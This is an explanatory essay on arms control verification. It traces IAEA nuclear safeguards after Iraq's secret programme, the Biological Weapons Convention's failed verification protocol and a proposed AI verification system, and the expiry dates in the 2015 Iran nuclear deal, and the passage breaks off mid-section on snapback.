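The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The agency first applied safeguards in 1959, to one research reactor in Japan, and now has safeguards agreements with almost every country. Until the 1990s its inspectors checked little beyond what a state had declared. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq, which they had been inspecting twice a year, had run a secret weapons programme for about a decade. The IAEA and its members then strengthened the system, partly by using rights the agency already had and partly through a new protocol that each state could accept or refuse.

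### From single facilities to whole countries

Safeguards began with the countries that exported reactors and uranium. They wanted to know that buyers were using these supplies peacefully, and some sent their own inspectors. The IAEA, founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy as well as control it, gradually took over this work. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces how the system grew. In January 1961 the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, approved general rules for reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. By 1968 it had extended them to larger reactors, fuel factories, and plants that reprocess used fuel to extract plutonium.

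These agreements usually covered only listed items, such as a reactor that another country had supplied, so a state could legally run an uninspected reactor next to an inspected one.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force on March 5, 1970, required much more. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. No system designed for this existed when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, so the treaty obliged each of these states to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA. Nearly 50 countries worked out a model text in 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971. Agreements based on this text are called comprehensive safeguards agreements. The NPT was therefore a phased agreement, and unlike the 1963 test ban it made the next stage of verification compulsory. The five recognised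 nuclear powers were exempt, though each later offered some facilities for inspection.

### Keeping the books

Under a comprehensive agreement, the state first declares its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility that handles it. Inspectors check the design, and then they and the operator treat the facility as one or more "material balance areas", zones where they can measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves.

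The operator measures the material at agreed points and keeps records, and the state reports the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors audit the records, count and weigh items, measure their radiation, and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents. From time to time the operator takes a full inventory, and the inspectors work out the balance:

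unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 150 and ships 120. It should have 430 kilograms left. If the inventory comes to 427, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for, which could be measurement error or theft.

The IAEA judges losses of nuclear material against a "significant quantity", the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a weapon, within three months if it is in used reactor fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium. The deadlines reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

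Accounting works less well at large plants. If a plant handles 4,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5 percent, the error could be 20 kilograms, or two and a half significant quantities. Experts working with the IAEA recognised that at the largest reprocessing plants, accounting could not detect the loss of one significant quantity in a year.

The model agreement covers diversion "for purposes unknown" as well as diversion to weapons. A state that cannot explain missing material may therefore be in breach, and inspectors do not have to prove that the material went into a bomb.

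### A gap the designers knew about

Accounting can show that declared material is still in place, but not that the state has declared everything. The IAEA had the legal right and duty to apply safeguards to all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not. In practice, its methods could find undeclared activity only if that activity left traces at a declared facility, such as a shortage of uranium.

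The agency knew that a state might build a separate programme with no such links. According to Carlson and colleagues, it did not look for one because it thought that the methods of the time would detect no signs of it and that states would never accept inspectors "roaming around" their territory. It also expected governments with good intelligence services to notice a secret programme and report it. The model agreement allowed "special inspections" of undeclared places after consultation with the state, but the IAEA had to know where to go.

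The result was a narrow assurance. In its statement for 1986, when Iraq was building its secret programme, the agency reported no sign that anyone had diverted a significant amount of safeguarded material. It concluded that the material "remained in peaceful nuclear activities or was otherwise adequately accounted for".

### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. Thorne, who led one of the later inspections, reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but national governments held what little solid information existed.

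In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and gave the IAEA broad rights to inspect. Iraq at first denied having any. The first team arrived in May and soon found most of the safeguarded fuel, some of which the Iraqis had buried in farmland during the bombing. At another site, Tarmiya, the team noticed an electricity supply far too large for the transformer factory Iraq had declared.

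Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs just after the team had left. In June the next team tracked the discs to a military camp and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles trying to leave with the equipment. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium electromagnetically. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and later abandoned it. On July 7 Iraq admitted to working on three enrichment methods and declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported natural uranium.

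In September inspectors seized documents from two buildings in Baghdad, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the parking lot for days to try to get the papers back. One of the documents was a progress report on bomb design. An article in Physics Today estimated that the whole programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion.

Iraq had kept its programme outside the accounting system rather than cheating within it. Years of work had raised the chance of detection, *p* in the deterrence formula, for theft from a declared facility, but *p* stayed close to zero for a secret plant. The assumption that other governments would raise the alarm also proved wrong. According to a history published by the IAEA, without the war the agency might not have discovered the programme until Iraq openly showed that it had a bomb.

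Iraq eventually planned to take declared material as well. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to turn its safeguarded highly enriched uranium into a weapon, according to exportcontrols.info. The IAEA learned of this only in 1995. Inspectors came twice a year, so Iraq might have had months to work before they found the material missing.

### What the agency could do without new consent

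Some governments wanted stronger safeguards even before inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in 1991. Mayhew (2023) notes that delegates at the 1990 NPT review conference drafted recommendations but did not formally adopt them. The discoveries in Iraq greatly sped up reform.

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could carry out special inspections anywhere in a state with a comprehensive agreement if it had reason to suspect undeclared activity. The IAEA then found evidence that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 demanded a special inspection of two apparent waste stores there. North Korea refused, and the inspectors did not get in even after the Board found it in breach.

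That year the agency began a reform plan called Programme 93+2, because it was supposed to take two years. The plan had two parts, divided by legal authority. The first contained measures that the IAEA believed existing agreements already allowed:

- analysing all available information about a state, including open sources
- getting the designs of new facilities earlier and checking them again later
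- making unannounced inspections
- taking environmental samples at declared facilities

The second part would require states to declare much more and to let inspectors go beyond declared facilities. The agency decided to seek new legal authority for these measures by asking each state to sign an agreement.

### Cotton swipes

Environmental sampling let inspectors detect more at places they were already allowed to enter. In Iraq, they had to investigate buildings that had been bombed and then stripped by Iraqi workers. They wiped items from one damaged facility with cotton towels, and the IAEA recounts that laboratory analysis found uranium of every kind from depleted to highly enriched. Other samples showed that Iraq had secretly produced a small amount of plutonium.

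Environmental sampling works because nuclear processes shed tiny particles, however well the operator seals the equipment. Inspectors wipe a surface with a clean cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles collected. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235. If an operator declares that a plant enriches uranium to 5 percent and a swipe picks up particles at 60 percent, the state has to explain whether the plant enriched uranium beyond the declared level or the particles came from somewhere else.

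Material accounting can miss a loss of several kilograms at a large plant, but a swipe sample can reveal undeclared work from a speck of dust, even after the operator has removed the equipment. However, the sample does not show how much material the operator made, and an inspector has to be on site to take it. Satellite images cannot replace inspectors. High-resolution commercial images became available at the end of 1999, while Iraq was keeping inspectors out. Jacques Baute, who directed the IAEA's work on Iraq, found the images useful for planning inspections but far from enough to tell whether nuclear work was going on (Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*).

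The Board approved environmental sampling in 1995, after field trials at 12 nuclear facilities, without requiring any state to sign a new agreement. Inspectors began routine sampling the next year and had collected swipe samples at 81 facilities by the end of 1999.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

The Board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, including research and waste, and on its trade in specialised nuclear equipment, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to places beyond the declared facilities and can take environmental samples more widely.

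Baute argues that these powers would have allowed the IAEA to prevent most of Iraq's secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is plausible, since inspectors were already on the site and could have asked to see the building next door. The argument is weaker for Tarmiya, because inspectors would first have needed a reason to go there. Iraq could also have moved more of its work away from Tuwaitha in response.

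A state that accepts a Protocol can get fewer routine inspections in return. The IAEA can cut them back if it finds no diversion and no sign of undeclared activity, and so issues a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The agency will not draw this conclusion for a state without a Protocol, and signing one does not guarantee it. For 2024, the IAEA reached it for only 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol.

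By June 30, 2025, Protocols were in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

### States that have stayed out

The NPT requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement but not an Additional Protocol. Brazil wants the Protocol to remain voluntary and opposes treating it as the standard for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Brazil also enriches its own uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and it may want to keep some of that technology from inspectors. South Africa has a Protocol and wants every state to adopt one, but agrees that doing so is voluntary. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) shows that Argentina had no Protocol as of May 2023. Iran began applying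 one in 2016 and stopped in 2021.

Saudi Arabia has not signed a Protocol either, although it plans to build power reactors and eventually produce its own nuclear fuel. In July 2026 President Trump announced a nuclear cooperation agreement with Riyadh, which Congress had not approved by mid-November. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, the agreement would let the IAEA visit any place on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if inspectors are already there, but would not give it access to undeclared sites.

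Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the terms "very satisfactory" but acknowledged that a Protocol provides more access. Under these terms, inspectors could have seen all of Tuwaitha if Iraq had listed the whole site, but they could not have seen Tarmiya. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would do the same "as soon as possible", according to the Arms Control Association. That makes a right to look for undeclared work especially valuable in Saudi Arabia, and may also be why the government is reluctant to grant it.

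### Why access came more slowly than technique

Environmental sampling spread quickly because the Board could approve it for every comprehensive agreement at once, but wider access required each government to accept an Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that the Board approved Algeria's Protocol in 2004, Algeria signed it in 2018, and it was still not in force at the end of 2024. In the five years to mid-2025, the number of states with Protocols in force rose only from 136 to 144. Joining is voluntary, so states with little to hide can sign early while those that most need watching stay out.

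Iraq is probably why the Protocol was adopted in 1997 after the proposals of 1990 had failed. It may not be the only reason, since the Cold War ended in the same years and North Korea's refusal added to the pressure. The change took six years, which was fast compared with the sixteen that the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took to enter into force.

The line between technique and access is not always clear. The IAEA was making more use of information about a state as a whole to plan its inspections. In 2012, several governments objected that the agency had not asked the Board for formal approval and that its conclusions might become political. After two years of debate, member states accepted the approach on condition that the agency kept strictly to existing agreements.

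Even a small correction can take decades if each state has to agree to it separately. The IAEA gives states with very little nuclear material a simplified arrangement called a small quantities protocol. The original version suspended most inspection rights and did not require an initial report on what material the state had. The IAEA's Board tightened the standard text in 2005, but states with the old version had to agree to the change. Saudi Arabia gave up the old version only in the year to June 2025, despite repeated requests. Thirteen states still had it then, and the IAEA no longer issues safeguards conclusions for them.

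## The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and entered into force in March 1975. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Lauds Move to Strengthen Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), Kofi Annan called it the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. Almost every country has joined. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA could give its inspectors better tools, but the biological convention had no inspectors and still has none.

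### A ban that depends on purpose

Parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also give up equipment designed to deliver these germs or toxins as weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

*The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a set of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, explains that the convention prohibits everything relevant to biological weapons unless a party holds it for a permitted purpose, in suitable types and amounts. The ban therefore covers even undiscovered pathogens.

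The convention is hard to monitor because the legality of an activity depends on its purpose. A laboratory may legally grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but growing the same culture to fill bombs is a violation. By contrast, inspectors who counted missile launchers did not need to know what the owner intended to do with them.

### Why states signed without inspections

In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more and were less willing to give up. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty existed. American officials considered them slow and unpredictable, and expected nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. The Soviet Union wanted a single ban on both kinds until March 1971, when it accepted a separate ban on biological weapons that committed the parties to keep negotiating on chemical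 weapons.

An early British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate reports that a state had used biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union left this provision out of the text they agreed in 1971. American officials doubted that any inspection system could find a secret programme, and Moscow was also refusing to allow inspectors at its missile bases.

Western governments accepted a very low chance of detection (*p* in the deterrence formula) because they thought the gain from cheating (*G*) was small. But deterrence depends on how large the violator thinks the gain is, and Soviet leaders valued biological weapons far more than Nixon did.

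The convention requires parties to consult each other about any problem, but it does not provide for inspections. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one of itself.

States have rarely used either procedure. In 1997 Cuba called a consultation to accuse the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and the other parties reached no clear conclusion. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. After a consultation failed to settle the matter, Russia made the first formal complaint to the Security Council. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

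### The Soviet programme

Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its work on biological weapons. It hid much of this work inside Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that officially made drugs and vaccines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

The first strong sign of a Soviet violation came in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site.

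In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British officials used his account to press Moscow for access, and in January 1991 they visited several sites. They saw chambers for testing how germs spread through the air, but their hosts said the work was defensive.

President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped the Sverdlovsk victims' locations and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. In September 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on further visits, but it never let either country into its military biological sites, and the visits soon stopped.

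The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, ran a very large programme in breach of it for about fifteen years. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not the work inside, and the decisive evidence came from a defector.

### Declarations and the expert study

The parties first tried to strengthen the convention by sharing information. In 1986 they agreed to exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added declarations on vaccine factories, defence programmes and past weapons work.

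These declarations are voluntary in practice, and no organisation checks them. In a typical year of the 2010s, about 70 to 80 of the 170 to 180 parties sent one. Participation later rose above half. Filing one is weak evidence of compliance, since the Soviet Union did so in the late 1980s while its Biopreparat programme was making weapons.

The parties also asked government experts to study verification from a scientific and technical point of view. In 1992 and 1993 the experts assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite images to inspections and permanent instruments at factories. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could make violations harder to hide. In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement.

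### The draft protocol

After six years of talks, the group had a 343-page draft full of disputed passages in brackets. Its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with a 218-page compromise in 2001.

Under Tóth's text, states would declare certain laboratories and factories, and a new international organisation would make routine visits to some of them. A state that suspected a violation could also request an investigation, including at an undeclared site. When the group met that July, more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported the text as the basis for an agreement, according to *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001).

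On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) write in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that Washington's criticisms were well known, but that few states had expected it to reject the whole format of the negotiations as well.

### The American objections

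Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would catch almost no violators. In a speech reprinted in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, and that the list would keep changing. States could therefore declare only a fairly arbitrary selection of sites, and inspectors could visit only some of those. Most visits would be in countries with large biotechnology industries, which he considered the least likely to be building weapons.

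Some invented figures show how strong this objection is. If a country has 5,000 relevant sites, declares 200 and receives ten routine visits a year, the chance that inspectors visit any particular site in a year is on average

(200 / 5,000) × (10 / 200) = 0.002,

or 0.2 percent. A government that puts its weapons work at an undeclared site faces no risk at all from these visits.

Mahley contrasted this with chemical weapons. The chemicals needed to make them are toxic and corrosive, so relatively few factories produce them, and those factories need recognisable equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 could therefore require states to declare all such factories and let inspectors visit them regularly. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be switched to weapons work. The American government had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible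 would not give useful and complete information.

The other main objection was that visits would expose secrets. A drug company's production capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it keeps costs down. The United States, which had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks, also feared that declarations would help an enemy find weak points. Rivals could make false accusations, which a company might be able to refute only by revealing more.

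Visits could reveal almost nothing about weapons and still reveal too much about business. An inspector who measures a fermentation tank can learn how much a company can produce without learning whether the company's government plans to misuse the tank.

### The replies

Supporters said that Mahley was faulting the protocol for not detecting violations with high confidence, which its negotiators had never expected it to do. They wanted to increase the risk that a violator would be found out, and to give honest states a way to answer false charges. The possibility of an investigation also mattered more than the calculation above suggests. If a defector like Pasechnik named a secret laboratory, the protocol would give other states a legal way to investigate it. Without such a tip, they would not know where to look, which had been the IAEA's problem in Iraq.

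Pearson, Dando and Sims argued that the protocol, export controls, defences against disease, and the threat of sanctions or force might together persuade a government that biological weapons were not worth having, even if none of them could do so alone. The three were not neutral, since they worked on a project to strengthen the convention, but they could cite America's own record. In April 1999 the United States and its NATO allies had called for a legally binding protocol with "effective verification measures". Pearson and colleagues also found that the United States had submitted only 16 of the group's more than 450 working papers, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa.

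On secrecy, an article from the Arms Control Association argued that the text already protected confidential information and gave Washington generous terms on every point Washington had called critical. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told Congress that the protocol was clearly imperfect but would make the United States safer, according to USINFO (2001).

The dispute about secrets was partly about how much risk to accept for a modest gain. Nobody had shown that visits would harm companies or that they would deter a determined government. Large trials of the proposed visits and investigations could have produced better evidence on both points.

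The talks might have stalled even if the United States had accepted the text. Some delegations wanted the protocol to end the arrangements through which exporting countries coordinate their controls on biological equipment and materials. The United States and its allies were very unlikely to agree to that.

Because the group worked by consensus, the American refusal ended the negotiations. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) notes that several delegations had wanted to continue. In 1996, states had overcome a similar block by taking the nuclear test ban to a vote in the UN General Assembly, but nobody did this with the protocol. At a review conference in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. At later meetings, states discussed subjects such as laboratory security but did not negotiate on verification.

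### The working group since 2022

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the parties created a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific advice and help for poorer countries. It also works by consensus, and it hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. Separately, Russian objections to the role of observers have reduced the convention's annual meetings to procedural decisions.

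By the end of August 2026 negotiators had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure overstates how close they were to a deal, because the remaining disputes included trade restrictions and the use of consensus itself, and agreement on individual paragraphs is not binding until the states adopt the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

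The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

The draft recommends that a review conference in 2027 set up another working group to discuss possible measures, so even complete success at this session would not create a verification system. Delegations still disagree about whether those measures should be legally binding. In February 2026 the United States proposed that the new group focus on the articles that ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the convention's promises of technical cooperation.

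### The American AI proposal

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a striking change from more than two decades of American opposition. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

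Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), written by a longtime observer of the convention's meetings, reports that the government published no plan and submitted no working paper that December, and instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva on December 15. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who later accused China of a nuclear test, suggested that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI.

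According to the daily reports from the August 2026 session, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. The reports mention no American proposal for an AI system.

AI might still help monitors. Fluegel suggests using it to search public information for signs of a secret programme, which could tell investigators where to look. But it would not give them the right to enter a laboratory, and it would have difficulty distinguishing legal from illegal work, since, as Mahley described, both can leave the same traces. Fluegel reports that experts disagree about how useful AI would be, and that none expects it alone to make up for the treaty's lack of verification.

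### Was the weak treaty to blame?

The 1972 treaty did not end the pressure for verification. After the Cold War, states spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol, and most of them were ready to build on the final text. This weakens one explanation for the failure, which is that the treaty let governments stop too early by giving them a ban without creating an organisation to improve the monitoring.

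The countries that signed the weak treaty in 1972 also gave up little. The Soviet Union was refusing all inspections, so the realistic alternative was probably no treaty. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union could have built the same weapons, and Britain and the United States would have had a weaker basis for demanding answers in the 1990s.

The other explanation is that biology is too hard to monitor. Daley draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who point out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, often in a building full of legitimate commercial secrets. This difficulty probably ruled out a treaty that could detect most violations, but not one that made large programmes riskier. The Soviet programme needed thousands of staff and specialised test chambers, and visitors with good information found some of those chambers in 1991. A small programme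 would be much harder to find.

Comparisons with other treaties do not show whether politics or biology better explains the convention's weak verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The biological convention received 18.82 and START I received 58.69. They think political conditions explain such low scores better than the danger of the weapons does, but their scores do not measure how easily monitors can observe each weapon. The comparison with chemical weapons has the same limitation. In 1993 states agreed to a ban on producing them that included inspectors, without having first signed a weaker production ban, but chemical factories are also easier to recognise than biological weapons facilities.

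The difficulty of monitoring biology therefore explains why the protocol was modest, and disputes over secrets and trade help explain why states did not adopt even that. The 1972 treaty probably also made the protocol easier to reject, because the United States could turn down verification and still have a treaty against biological weapons. On the day he rejected the protocol, Mahley told reporters that the ban remained a "solemn obligation" for all 143 parties, as USINFO (2001) reported.

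## The Iran nuclear deal and its expiry dates

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's ability to make material for a nuclear bomb, and in return other countries lifted economic sanctions. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it had close monitoring from the start. It also set out its later stages in advance, with dates on which most limits would expire. Critics considered those dates a serious flaw, but the deal broke down before the main ones arrived. The United States withdrew in 2018, Iran reduced inspectors' access in 2021, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By late 2026 the IAEA had lost track of near-weapons-grade uranium.

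### The interim agreement of 2013

The dispute was mainly about enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Power reactors typically need less than 5 percent and bombs about 90 percent. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes. China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States negotiated with Iran alongside the European Union, as a group known as the E3/EU+3. On November 24, 2013, the group and Iran reached an interim agreement in Geneva, the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013).

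The agreement lasted six months and the parties could renew it. Iran promised not to enrich uranium above 5 percent, install more centrifuges or start up idle ones. It would dilute part of its uranium enriched to 20 percent and keep the rest as oxide for reactor fuel. It also paused work on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. In return, the other side suspended some sanctions and stopped trying to reduce Iran's oil exports further.

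Inspectors gained daily access to Natanz and Fordow, Iran's two enrichment plants. They could also visit uranium mines and the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges. Ordinary safeguards focus on nuclear material, so they had largely excluded workshops that held no uranium.

Under the freeze, Iran could not expand its programme while diplomats talked. This was useful because they had hoped to have a final deal in operation within a year but needed more than two. The parties also agreed in the 2013 interim agreement that the final limits would expire, which later became very controversial. The limits would last for a "specified long-term duration", whose length was still to be decided, and after that other countries would treat Iran's programme like that of any other NPT member without nuclear weapons.

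### Four dates and what they triggered

The E3/EU+3 and Iran finished negotiating the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* in Vienna on July 14, 2015. The UN Security Council endorsed it six days later in Resolution 2231. *Annex V*, the deal's implementation plan, lists what each side had to do at each stage.

The deal took effect on Adoption Day, October 18, 2015, 90 days after the endorsement. At first the parties only had to prepare to carry it out. The United States and the EU drew up the legal acts that would lift sanctions, and Iran told the IAEA that it would apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

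Implementation Day would come on whatever date the IAEA verified that Iran had taken the agreed steps, such as putting its excess centrifuges into monitored storage and disabling the core of the Arak reactor. The IAEA confirmed this on January 16, 2016, and the main nuclear sanctions ended the same day.

Transition Day would come eight years after Adoption Day, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. Arent Fox's *Iran Nuclear Timeline* (2018) gives October 18, 2023, as the latest possible date. On that day, the EU would end more of its sanctions, the US administration would ask Congress to repeal US sanctions, and Iran's government would ask its parliament to ratify the Additional Protocol.

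On Termination Day, October 18, 2025, Resolution 2231 would expire and the Security Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme, unless the old UN sanctions had returned by then.

Implementation Day depended on evidence from inspectors, but the two later stages could begin simply because a set date had arrived. Transition Day would come early if the IAEA reached a favourable conclusion, and on its set date otherwise. The negotiators could have made Transition Day conditional on that conclusion, but Iran would have had good reason to refuse, since the agency often withholds it even from states that apply the Protocol.

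### Limits and monitoring on separate clocks

The four dates mostly governed sanctions. The nuclear commitments had their own durations, counted from Implementation Day unless the text gave another starting point.

| Type | Commitment | Length | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | At most 5,060 centrifuges, all of the oldest type, enriching at Natanz | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Limit | Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | 15 years | January 2031 |
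| Limit | Stockpile of no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Limit | No enrichment or nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring | Daily access to Natanz on request | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring | Deadlines for settling access disputes | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring | Tracking of centrifuge rotors and bellows, and of the machines that make them | 20 years | January 2036 |
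| Monitoring | Tracking of all uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Monitoring | Additional Protocol | Provisional from January 2016, with ratification to be sought by October 2023 | None if ratified |

The enrichment limit was valuable because most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant loses none of those 7, it has to remove about 809 other atoms to reach 3.67 percent, and another 179 to reach 60 percent. From there it has to remove only about 4 more to reach 90 percent.

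The two longest monitoring duties dealt with the problem the IAEA had faced in Iraq, a secret plant with no links to declared ones. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges. If inspectors track all the ore concentrate and every centrifuge rotor, a government building a secret plant also has to hide a mine and a centrifuge factory, each with people and equipment that somebody might notice.

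The deal also set deadlines for getting into undeclared sites. If Iran's explanations did not satisfy the IAEA, the agency could request access, and the two sides had 14 days to agree on terms. A commission of the deal's eight participants then had up to 7 days to advise on a solution, and Iran had 3 days to carry it out:

14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days.

The United States, the EU, Britain, France and Germany together had the five votes needed to approve a visit, so Iran could not block one even with Russian and Chinese support. In 24 days Iran could have removed computers or small equipment, though uranium particles would have been much harder to clean up.

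The deal at first required Iran only to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally, without ratifying it. Iran had previously done this from December 2003 to February 2006 and then stopped, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In 2023 the deal would have required the government only to seek ratification, which parliament could refuse.

### The argument over sunset clauses

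Critics said the sunset clauses would make a later build-up legal. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that almost all the restrictions would expire in about a decade, and that Iran could then build a large enrichment industry without breaking any promise. The deal's preface supports this reading, since it describes a "gradual evolution" towards a commercial enrichment programme. Iran could start making parts of advanced centrifuges after eight years and complete machines after ten, at up to 200 a year of each of two types.

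President Obama partly conceded the point. In a radio interview that April, he said that by about year 13 to 15, Iran might need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb. But American officials estimated that before the deal Iran needed only two or three months, and that the limits would keep that time at a year or more for a decade. Defenders thought the extra time was worth having even if it was temporary. They also pointed out that Iran's promise never to acquire nuclear weapons had no expiry date. Neither did the deal's ban on weapons work such as computer simulations of a nuclear explosion.

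The defenders' other argument, that monitoring would outlast the limits, is only partly right. Inspectors would have continued to track rotors and ore, which made a secret plant riskier. But their daily access to Natanz was due to expire on the same day as the limits on enrichment level and stockpile. After that, Iran could have enriched uranium to a high level at a declared plant, and inspectors would have depended on ordinary safeguards to notice a sudden move towards a bomb.

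Monitoring also cannot replace a limit that has expired. The build-up is then legal, so even if inspectors see all of it, the penalty (*C* in the deterrence formula) is zero unless other governments are willing to punish legal behaviour. Good monitoring would still warn those governments, but if Iran could produce a bomb's worth of material in a week or two, they would have very little time to respond.

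The critics have a weaker case about what could have replaced the deal. Iran had accepted limits in 2013 on the understanding that they would end, and there is little sign that it would have accepted permanent ones. Without a deal, Iran would have faced no agreed limits on enrichment in 2016, let alone in 2031.

### Snapback

The deal's penalty for Iranian violations was "snapback", which would restore the old UN sanctions. A participant first had to bring its complaint to the deal's joint commission and could then take it to foreign ministers or an advisory board, a process of up to 35 days. If the complaint was still unresolved, the participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".

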